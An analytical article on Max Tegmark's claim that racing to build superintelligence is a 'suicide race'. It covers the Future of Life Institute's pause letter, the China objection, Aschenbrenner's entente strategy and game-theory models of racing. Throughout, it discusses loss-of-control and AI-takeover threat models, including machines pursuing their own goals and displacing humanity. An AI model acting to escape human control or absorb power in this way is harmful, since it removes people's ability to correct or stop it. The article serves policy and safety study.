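# The claim that competition for superintelligence is a "suicide race"

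## The AI race, the Future of Life Institute and the objection about China

"Suicide race" is the physicist Max Tegmark's name for the contest to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark says that whoever builds it first will lose control of it and everyone will lose, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded, have argued this since April 2023, mostly against people who say that competition with China means the United States must not slow down.

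Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, though definitions vary slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) defines it as AI "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", while Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has used the term for AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence would surpass AGI, and Tegmark expects it to follow soon after. His reason, reported by Reed Albergotti in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023), is that AI should improve very fast once machines do AI research better than people do.

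Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Tegmark traces the worry to Alan Turing, who, he says, said in 1951 that we should expect this once machines outsmart us.

"The AI race" is a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what people should do about it. A politician who says that America must win the race assumes that the problem is coming second, that China is the cause and that the answer is speed. Tegmark also uses the word "race" but disputes all three assumptions.

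### The institute and its letter

Tegmark is a Swedish American professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who, according to TIME, works where AI, physics and neuroscience meet. He founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Volunteers ran it at first, but it now has paid staff in the United States and Europe who lobby governments, make grants, support research and try to bring rivals together. The institute's *Our mission* lists its main subjects as advanced AI, militarized AI, nuclear war and "pro-social platforms". In 2023 it released a short film, *Artificial Escalation*, in which the United States and China put AI into their nuclear command systems and catastrophe follows.

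The Future of Life Institute became widely known through its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Its central demand was that all AI labs pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce, while policymakers would work on new regulators, liability for harm and the tracking of large pools of computing power.

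The letter's request was narrower than some readers thought. It did not cover systems already on the market or any research below the threshold. TIME corrected an interview with Tegmark that had described the letter as a call to pause all AI development.

When the news broke on March 29, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's count was 27,565 on May 5 and later passed 30,000. The earliest counts may be too high, because the institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names before it tightened its checks. One prominent signatory, Yi Zeng, worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

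No pause followed, and six months later Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate one. He said he had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should go "full steam ahead", because people who were anxious about it feared looking like Luddites.

### Two races under one name

The letter describes a race between companies. The institute wrote of "AI labs locked in an out-of-control race", and in its FAQ it guessed that the labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. Tegmark, speaking to Albergotti, compared the race to everybody driving at full speed toward a cliff because a lot of money lies just past the edge, while thick fog hides where the edge is. He added that many of the drivers imagine that once they get there they will have enough power to stop the others right behind them.

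A milder name for this corporate contest is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do, but which need not end in catastrophe. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the American version as a fight for market share and investors' cash. China has its own version. Prarthana Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, quotes Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, at the launch of its chatbot in March 2023. Li said Baidu was launching a product that was not yet perfect "because the market demands it."

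In the geopolitical race, the United States and China compete for economic and military power. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House presented winning the race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

News reports combine the race between countries with the race between companies because the same firms compete in both. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, opens with two countries that "keep racing" and then turns to the products of Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which compete with one another as well as with Anthropic and OpenAI. People in the industry do it too. In an April 2023 interview, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause because of China and also warned that companies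 could fall into a "race to the bottom", rushing to release products they did not understand.

The distinction matters because different people would have to stop each race. A government can stop a race between companies in its own country by passing a law. Nobody has that authority over both the United States and China, so the two would need an agreement and a way to check that each side keeps it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He says that parts of this are legally difficult without government support. He treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate step, to be attempted "to the extent this is possible", and says verification is a serious challenge.

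The objection about China changes the subject, in a sense. The institute had proposed a halt to the race between companies, and its critics replied with a point about the race between countries. That does not make it a bad reply, because if the leading companies are mostly American, a halt among companies is also a halt by the United States.

### The objection, from a sentence to a strategy

Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* on April 6, 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". He had a professional interest in the matter, since he chaired an organization devoted to American competitiveness in AI and other emerging technologies, as PYMNTS (2023) noted. But he also thought that people might be understating the dangers of AI. He wanted the industry to agree on guardrails by itself, because he thought very few people in government understood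 the technology.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, reached the same conclusion from the opposite view of the danger. In a June 2023 essay, he dismissed the idea that AI might turn on people, arguing that a machine is not alive and has no goals. He wrote that the greatest risk was "that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023), and his closing words on the contest were "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that China sees AI as a tool for authoritarian population control and intends to spread that use around the world.

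Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on the control of superhuman AI, gave the fullest version a year later in his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Lawfare pointed out that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the manuscript's thesis. Unlike Andreessen, he takes loss of control seriously, which makes his case harder to answer.

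He starts from military power. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists working day and night, and he thinks they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 dead against an Iraqi toll he puts at 20,000 to 50,000, and 31 tanks against more than 3,000. If ten years of progress fit into one, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would give a similar advantage. He believes it would be enough even to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. These conclusions depend on the assumed rate of compression, for which he has arguments but cannot yet have data.

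He then argued that China could reach superintelligence. He granted in 2024 that Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American labs. But he judged Chinese AI chips to be only two to three times worse per dollar than comparable Nvidia chips, and noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also thought China could steal the algorithms it lacked, because American labs guarded their secrets so poorly.

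Aschenbrenner also worries that the consequences of losing the race could not be reversed. Past dictatorships have ended through coups, revolts or defeat. A ruler with perfectly obedient robotic police and soldiers, and with AI systems to check every citizen for dissent, might never have to fear any of these.

He calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control held because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more gained little. An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would resemble disarmament to near zero, where a secret crash program of a few months could win everything. Both sides would know this, and each would fear that the other was about to act on it.

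Aschenbrenner's last step is to argue that safety itself requires a lead. He expects that developers may have to stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they are building, and he thinks only a country with a comfortable lead could do so. A two-month lead would leave the United States no time for this, but with two years it could spend some of the time on safety and then, once its victory was clear, offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for a ban on proliferation. He therefore wants any pause to come near the end, when the country has a lead to use, and thinks that pausing at the start would lose that lead. Plans for a coalition of democracies to gain such a lead by scaling AI quickly later became known as the "entente strategy".

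Aschenbrenner also concedes that in a neck-and-neck race, even a narrow American win would likely be a "pyrrhic victory" that had brought the world close to destroying itself. This is close to Tegmark's position, but they disagree about whether a country with a healthy lead could use it to keep control of a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks using a lead this way is "probably the safest path".

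Recent reports suggest that the American lead is small. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in October by the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put the gap at about 3%. The rankings change from month to month, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News. These gaps in measured performance do not convert directly into months, but they look more like the tight race that Aschenbrenner feared than the two-year lead he wanted.

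### Why advocates of a pause had to talk about the race

In July 2023 Andreessen said that his conversations about AI policy in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up (Steve Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). He was not a neutral witness, but later events support his account.

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, a much milder proposal than a pause, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it so, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Darlene Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Within the week Elliot Leavy (2026) repeated Schmidt's objection in the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had also asked Washington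 to keep advanced chips from China, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) describes a hostile reply from the Chinese commerce ministry. At the end of the month Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Alessandro Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

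Amodei accepts part of the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, did not mention China. It called for a pause that included all key actors, so critics who object that the United States would be stopping alone are objecting to a different proposal. But the letter was not binding, and the institute had not explained how a Chinese lab would be brought to take part.

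The institute first replied directly in its FAQ of March 31, 2023, a few days before Schmidt's interview. The reply is three sentences long and contains two different arguments. One is that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" That is true only if the pause is short and the lead is comfortable. The letter had called for "at least" six months, and elsewhere in the same FAQ the institute conceded that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than that, so anyone who took the whole program seriously had reason to doubt this argument. The narrowing gap has since weakened it further.

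The other argument is that nobody "wins" by developing super-powerful and potentially uncontrollable systems. On this view, the size of the lead makes no difference because such systems are not worth having. Tegmark built on this argument in his April 2023 essay for *TIME*, which introduced the phrase "suicide race".

Even if the race is suicidal, an advocate of a pause must also show that China would have reason to stop, because if China carries on and finishes, Americans who paused will suffer the same disaster as everyone else. When Albergotti pressed Tegmark on this in September 2023, Tegmark called the US-China problem "overhyped" and said that technology lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in control and is terrified that some Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. Each government would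 therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest, he said, and the governments would need to talk to each other only afterward, as the Americans and the Soviets had done about nuclear war.

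## How Tegmark and the institute worded the claim, 2023 to 2025

Tegmark said "suicide race" aloud before he used the phrase in *TIME*. On April 13, 2023, twelve days before the *TIME* essay came out, the podcaster Lex Fridman released a long conversation with him about the pause letter. In the episode's outline, the section on the letter runs about 25 minutes and the section called "Maintaining control" runs almost half an hour.

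Listeners quoted the line as "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made summary of the episode, words it more loosely and adds a condition, so that the contest becomes "a suicide race where everyone loses" if anyone loses control of their AI. Tegmark probably did attach conditions, because he attached some in what seems to be the next part of the conversation, transcribed as *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*. There he says that company heads such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI would lose control of an AGI just as anybody else would. He is "very confident" of this if AGI arrives very soon and as "a big black box that we don't understand". He also says he is quite confident that people could build a safer kind of AI, but not at the speed the companies were going.

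Tegmark's argument already included China. According to Video Highlight, he said that biologists held back from gene editing in the 1970s because they feared losing control over our species, then pointed out that the Chinese government had jailed a scientist for work it considered too risky in the same way. He took this as a sign that China also worries about losing control.

Most of the conversation, though, was about companies. Tegmark blamed their haste on "Moloch", a nickname for the competitive pressure that drives people toward a result none of them wants. His examples included overfishing and the beauty filters that influencers use because other influencers do. He also called the contest between labs a "race to the bottom", and repeated the phrase to The Guardian (2023) that September. Unlike Moloch, which is an explanation of why nobody drops out of the race, "suicide race" is a claim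 about what happens if somebody finishes it.

Tegmark also wanted people to win the "wisdom race" between the growing power of AI and their wisdom in managing it.

### The essay in *TIME*

The phrase "suicide race" takes up half a sentence near the end of Tegmark's (2023) essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. The essay is organized around the 2021 satire *Don't Look Up*, in which astronomers discover a comet on course for Earth and cannot get politicians or the media to take it seriously. Tegmark changes the comet to an asteroid. He lists thirteen common responses to the danger from AI, most of them reworded as remarks about an asteroid, starting with "There is no asteroid". The ninth is the objection about China, which he rewords as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first".

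Under that heading he gives three quick retorts to "But China!", which he calls the objection he hears most loudly:

- A six-month pause would not change the outcome of the geopolitical race. This repeats an argument from the institute's FAQ.
- Losing control to Chinese minds is no scarier than losing it to "alien digital minds that don't care about humans".
- The race to superintelligence is not one that "us" or "them" would win, because it is "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'"

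The retorts are sarcastic, each beginning with "As if". Tegmark does not argue for them there, but he supports the last one elsewhere in the essay. He cites the mathematician I. J. Good for the idea that AI will speed up its own progress, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". He then explains how people could die out without the machine hating them. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct, he writes, because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals for the rhinos' habitats and horns. "It" wins, then, when a very competent machine achieves its goals and people disappear as a side effect.

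The asteroid illustrates neglect well but a race poorly, because people don't build asteroids and can't make them arrive sooner by hurrying. The cliff, which Tegmark uses in the last paragraph, suits the argument better because people are moving toward the danger themselves and can still stop. He writes that people first have to agree that the cliff exists and that falling off it "benefits nobody". By September he had added the fog and the money beyond the edge that he described to Albergotti.

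Tegmark's comparison to the film *Don't Look Up* got more attention at first. The news site Futurism put it in a headline (Dupré, in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don’t Look Up”*), and the host of Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation* asked him to explain it in June 2023. He answered that humanity may be losing control over its future "and almost no one is talking about it", a complaint about the lack of discussion rather than about competition.

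### "The Hopium Wars"

Tegmark made his longest case for the phrase in "The Hopium Wars", an essay first published on October 13, 2024, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The essay is also known by the title of its audio version, *The AGI Entente Delusion* (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2024). He was answering Amodei's version of the entente strategy, in which the democracies would seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". Tegmark called Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" code for racing to build AGI. Amodei hoped the strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, but Tegmark thought an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother was more likely.

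The phrase now had its own section, "Why it's a suicide race", and a definition taken from game theory: both parties "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line".

"Hopium" is slang, from "hope" and "opium", for optimism that somebody clings to because it feels good. The title presumably also plays on Britain's nineteenth-century Opium Wars against China. Tegmark means the hope that people will be able to control AGI, which he thinks they are closer to building than to controlling. The image is weaker than the others because it describes his opponents' state of mind. Somebody with a workable plan for control would not be on hopium, so the word adds nothing until Tegmark shows that no such plan exists.

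He also borrows a line from *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer plays through every nuclear war scenario as a game and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". The computer plays both sides, so there is no war once it stops, whereas the United States could stop racing while China continued. One reader of Tegmark's essay objected that the winning move would be an agreement, which is different from not playing.

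The film also points to where the idea comes from. It is unclear whether anyone used "suicide race" in this sense before Tegmark, but people had similar worries early in the nuclear arms race. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), a character predicts that once both sides have nuclear missiles, the only thing left to improve will be the commanders' brains. Each side will therefore build a strategic computer, which will first demand to be made bigger. A parliament that stopped to debate the cost would give the other side the lead, so human control would shrink on both sides. The character had recommended "agreement at any price". In his story, unlike Tegmark's, the two machines keep playing against each other, with people as the pawns.

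A reader quoted this passage under the October essay. Tegmark replied that he had never seen it, and that a "military-AGI-industrial-complex suicide race" had been his worst nightmare since his teens. By his own account, then, the fear dates from the 1980s, but his reply doesn't establish when he first used the phrase.

### The reply to the "Manhattan Project"

A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Tegmark (2024) responded as president of the institute on November 20 in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, whose second paragraph begins, "An AGI race is a suicide race."

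Tegmark wrote the November statement for people who care about American power. He called the proposed project a threat to national security and accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. He thought the United States should instead build "tool AI", his term for controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals, and so reinforce American leadership "for generations to come". In October he had ended by describing a détente that would leave both countries far richer. The November wording leaves room for a contest with China over useful, controllable AI, which Tegmark plainly did not consider suicidal.

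Tegmark sounded more certain than his evidence allowed. He wrote that the world's leading experts agree that there is no way to predict or control a system better than humans at general problem-solving. He said this was why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had warned in 2023 that AGI could cause human extinction. But the sentence they signed, which Democracy Now! read on air that June, said only that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. It did not mention AGI or a race, and someone who thought the risk was small or manageable could sign it. One signer was Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose strategy Tegmark had attacked in October. His signature shows that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but not that he thought a race would be suicide.

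### The institute's wording in 2025

In March 2025 the institute's executive director again focused the argument on companies. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) called for closing "the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence and gave a chapter to the race for AGI. The *Keep the Future Human* website describes the racers as a few huge technology companies that want to automate much of the economy, and states that if the race continues much longer, "there is an inevitable winner: AI itself".

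This is close to the line in *TIME*, but Aguirre describes a different way for AI to take control. It becomes a faster, smarter and cheaper alternative to people, first in the economy and in decisions, and eventually in control of civilization. A company could bring this about through a series of sensible purchases, without the sudden intelligence explosion that Tegmark took from Good. In its later summary of *Control Inversion*, another of Aguirre's studies, the institute wrote that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

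In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. The word "race" does not appear in the statement, but Tegmark used it in the press release, which is now dated March 2026 on the institute's site. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll released with the statement found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and he seems to have subtracted that figure from 100%, though opposing unregulated development is not quite the same as opposing a race.

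That same month Tegmark divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who do not want to race at all. The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes him at the start of this argument, and its author concludes with dismay that most of the effective altruism movement belongs to the first group. "Race" was now an accusation even without "suicide". A simpler explanation for leaving "suicide" out is that the statement needed signatures from people as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and a plain call for a prohibition is easier to sign than a theory about how the race ends.

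### Who wins, and where the finish line is

The wording varies in three respects that affect the argument.

| Text | Who is racing | Toward what | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast, April 2023 | Mostly companies | AGI | Everyone loses |
| Tegmark in *TIME*, April 2023 | "Us" and "them" | Superintelligence | "It" wins |
| LessWrong (Curated & Popular), October 2024 | The United States and China | AGI | Both sides lose and machines win |
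| Tegmark for the institute, November 2024 | The United States and China | AGI | People lose control to the AI |
| Keep the Future Human, March 2025 | Technology companies | Ever more powerful systems | AI wins |

The endings can all be true at once, provided that "everyone" means every person, but some claim more than others. The claim that both sides lose concerns only two governments, and it is all Tegmark needs to answer the objection about China. The claim that nobody wins, which the institute made in its 2023 FAQ, extends the loss to companies and to countries that never entered the race. The claim that the machine wins adds that the machine wants something and gets it. This version is the most memorable and the easiest to attack, because Andreessen and others deny that machines have goals. Tegmark answers in *TIME* that nobody chased by a heat-seeking missile would be reassured to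 hear that AI can't have goals. He could avoid the dispute by saying only that both sides lose.

Tegmark did not use the words "no winner, only a loser" in the *TIME* essay, the October essay or the November statement. Such wording would be a paraphrase, and it does not fit his argument well, since he thinks that everybody loses and often that the machine wins.

The 2024 statement omits the "probably" of the *TIME* essay. This may not mean that Tegmark grew more certain, because he seems to have used the phrase without "probably" on the podcast before he ever wrote it with one. In October 2024 he put the uncertainty into a premise, that AGI "will probably happen before the alignment/control problem is solved". ("Alignment" means giving an AI goals that match people's.) In November he called the loss of control "almost inevitable".

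The conditions he had attached in the podcast, that AGI comes very soon and as a black box, mattered more than the adverb. In the November statement he called the resulting intelligence "inherently uncontrollable", but a sentence earlier he had called control an unsolved technical problem. If people can solve that problem, the race is suicidal only until they do. He put it this way in October, when he wrote that companies could make great profits from AGI once they had learned to control it. The unqualified claim also leaves less room for argument, because someone who fears a Chinese victory could accept that the race is probably suicidal and still weigh that probability against the danger of a permanent dictatorship.

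Tegmark also changed the endpoint of the race from superintelligence to AGI. In *TIME* he wrote that AGI could bring "enormous wealth and power to select individuals, companies and governments" before superintelligence arrived. By that account, a race that stopped at AGI could have a winner. In November 2024 he called it a "false hope" that AGI would give its creator power. He had a reason to treat AGI and superintelligence as one, since he had cited a forecast in *TIME* that superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year. He was also answering people who had proposed to race to AGI.

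Part of the shift from "AGI" to "superintelligence" is only a change of label. In *TIME*, AGI meant AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people can, including AI development. By October 2024 it meant AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level, and in the November statement Tegmark based his argument on "any system better than humans at general cognition". The institute's 2025 press release defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is hardly more demanding than his 2024 definition of AGI.

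The evidence that would count against the claim still depends on whether the race is to AGI or to superintelligence. If a company builds a human-level system, keeps control of it and grows powerful, then "an AGI race is a suicide race" is false, at least for AGI as Tegmark defined it in October 2024. That outcome would not disprove the sentence in *TIME*, because nobody would have reached superintelligence yet.

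## The payoffs that separate a suicide race from an arms race

Under Tegmark's October 2024 definition, the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides of a suicide race "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". The distinction applies whether the finish line is AGI or superintelligence. Because the harm comes when either side finishes, dropping out does not protect a country whose rival continues.

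Tegmark's definition compares the winner with the loser. A government deciding whether to race needs to compare racing with holding back, and the better choice can depend on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, shows how dangerous superintelligence would have to be for Tegmark's advice to follow, but not how dangerous it is.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Two states each choose to race or to hold back:

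- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- If a state builds the machine and keeps control of it, that state gets +10 and its rival gets −10.
- If whoever builds the machine loses control of it, both states get −100.
- If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

Let q1 be the chance of loss of control if only one state races, and q2 the chance if both do.

A state that races alone can expect 10 × (1 − q1) − 100 × q1, which simplifies to 10 − 110 × q1. Holding back would give it 0, so racing alone is better only if q1 is below 1/11, or about 9%.

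Now suppose the rival is racing. A state that holds back has an expected payoff of −10 × (1 − q1) − 100 × q1, or −10 − 90 × q1. If it races too, it is as likely to gain 10 as to lose 10, so these cancel out and leave only the expected loss from disaster, −100 × q2. Holding back is therefore better only if q2 is more than 0.1 + 0.9 × q1.

| q1 and q2 | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Best choice |
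|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | +4.5 | −14.5 | −5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30% and 35% | −23 | −37 | −35 | Do what the rival does |
| 30% and 50% | −23 | −37 | −50 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

At 5% and 5%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets −5 instead of the 0 it would get if neither raced.

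If the risk of losing control is 30% when one state races and 35% when both do, the states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. Racing alone is much worse for a state than holding back along with its rival. If the rival is already racing, a state's expected loss is 35 if it joins and 37 if it stays out. Joining raises the risk by five percentage points but gives the state an even chance of winning if nobody loses control.

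At 30% and 50%, a second racer adds so much danger that a state does best to hold back even if its rival has already started racing.

The two formulas also allow a game of chicken, for example at 5% and 20%. Racing alone then yields +4.5, but if both states race, each gets −20, which is worse than the −14.5 for staying out. Each state wants to race while the other stays out. Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and then offer China a deal looks roughly like this.

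The assurance game shows that Tegmark's two descriptions can both be true of one race. At a 30% chance of losing control, a state that races alone can expect a payoff of −23 and its rival −37, so the winner ends up better off than the loser, but both lose massively. The gap between them closes only when loss of control is certain. At any lower risk, winning still leaves a state better off than its rival, and this advantage can draw a frightened state into the race.

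### When "the only winning move is not to play"

Tegmark's line from *WarGames* is correct if loss of control is certain. Everyone then gets −100 if anyone races, so holding back is never worse than racing, and it is much better if the rival also holds back.

Even if the danger is 99% whether one state races (q1) or both do (q2), a state facing a racing rival can expect −99.1 from holding back and −99 from racing, so racing is slightly better. Racing is the better reply whenever q1 and q2 are equal and below 100%, because the rival has already created the danger and a second racer does not increase it.

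So "not to play" needs one of two things: a rival who also holds back, or a race that itself adds much danger.

How much risk a second racer must add before staying out is the better choice depends on the starting risk and on how bad loss of control is. With q1 at 30%, the second racer would have to add more than seven percentage points. If loss of control means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold falls to 0.7 points. Somebody who thinks extinction is almost infinitely bad should therefore refuse to join if joining adds any danger. But if joining adds no danger, the badness of extinction doesn't affect the choice.

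A state doesn't need to be sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. In the assurance game at 30% and 35%, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is above 8%, because a state loses much more by racing when the rival holds back than by holding back when the rival races. When the danger is lower, a state needs more trust. At 12% and 12%, which is also an assurance game, that chance must be above 73%.

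Tegmark seems to think the real situation resembles 30% and 50%. Replying to readers of the October essay, he wrote that the United States and China would each hold back unilaterally, without needing an agreement, out of national self-interest once their leaders understood the "game theory payout matrix". One reader answered that each country would pause if and only if it could confirm that the other had, which describes an assurance game. Another pointed out that if the United States were highly confident that China would race regardless, racing could be the best US strategy even if an AI takeover was highly likely.

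The arithmetic supports that last objection if an American race would add little to the danger. Tegmark's essay gives a reason to think it would add a lot. He writes that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. But he does not estimate how much danger this would add, and his definition does not require it to add any.

### How competition could add danger

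The best-known model of corner-cutting, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older than the phrase "suicide race". It describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. No team can opt out, but each chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

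A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster at that point is 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if that number is negative. Here n is the number of teams, e is the level of enmity between them, and µ is the top of the range of skill. When µ is 1, a team can make up for even the largest gap in skill by dropping every precaution. In that case, with maximum enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

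If two such teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. This is worrying because rankings put Chinese models a few percent behind American ones.

The model supports Tegmark's premise that competition adds danger, but only for racers who fear defeat enough relative to disaster. The figures of 50% and 67% assume maximum enmity, at which defeat is as bad as disaster. In the worked example, disaster is ten times as bad as defeat, which is an enmity of about 0.18 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. The chance of disaster for two teams then drops to zero if nobody knows anyone's skill and to 17% if everybody knows everyone's. Teams that believed they were in a suicide race would be much more careful than teams that feared defeat as much as disaster. People who do not accept Tegmark's account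 of the stakes are the most likely to cut corners, which may be why he spends so much of the October essay calling his opponents deluded.

A race can also add danger without anyone being reckless. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Safety researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it in their own work before the next replaced it. Tests for dangerous abilities would also lose much of their value, since discovering that a system is unsafe helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

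### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who want to race usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worthless because each side gains by breaking it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing lead instead to an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma".

They adopt two of those assumptions without defending them. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. Then they ask what else would have to be true.

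A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped. It could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved in a sudden leap, since rivals would keep up with gradual progress or interfere before the system was complete. But a sudden leap is also when control is hardest, because methods that worked on weaker systems may not carry over and nobody has time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that whatever increases the advantage also increases the danger, an argument that doesn't require them to estimate the chance of losing control. They add two other dangers, a preemptive attack by the losing side and a takeover of the winning country by the few people who control the system.

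Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The published table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This explains why they think inspectors with only a moderate chance of catching a cheat could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

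The argument is strongest against people like Aschenbrenner, who accept both assumptions. It does not apply to someone who expects a smaller advantage, but that person also has less reason to race. The argument does not show that a state should hold back alone, because in the game it describes, a state that expects its rival to race should race as well.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a stronger conclusion, that racing is in nobody's self-interest, but start from payoffs that are less favorable to that conclusion. They represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. After describing the dangers of a race, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each side still does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4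 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). They write that only the order of the payoffs matters, and this change doesn't alter the order.

They acknowledge being unsure whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will, and they set aside the possibility that extinction is far worse than an opponent's victory. That possibility is central to Tegmark's case, so their payoff matrix understates the argument for holding back.

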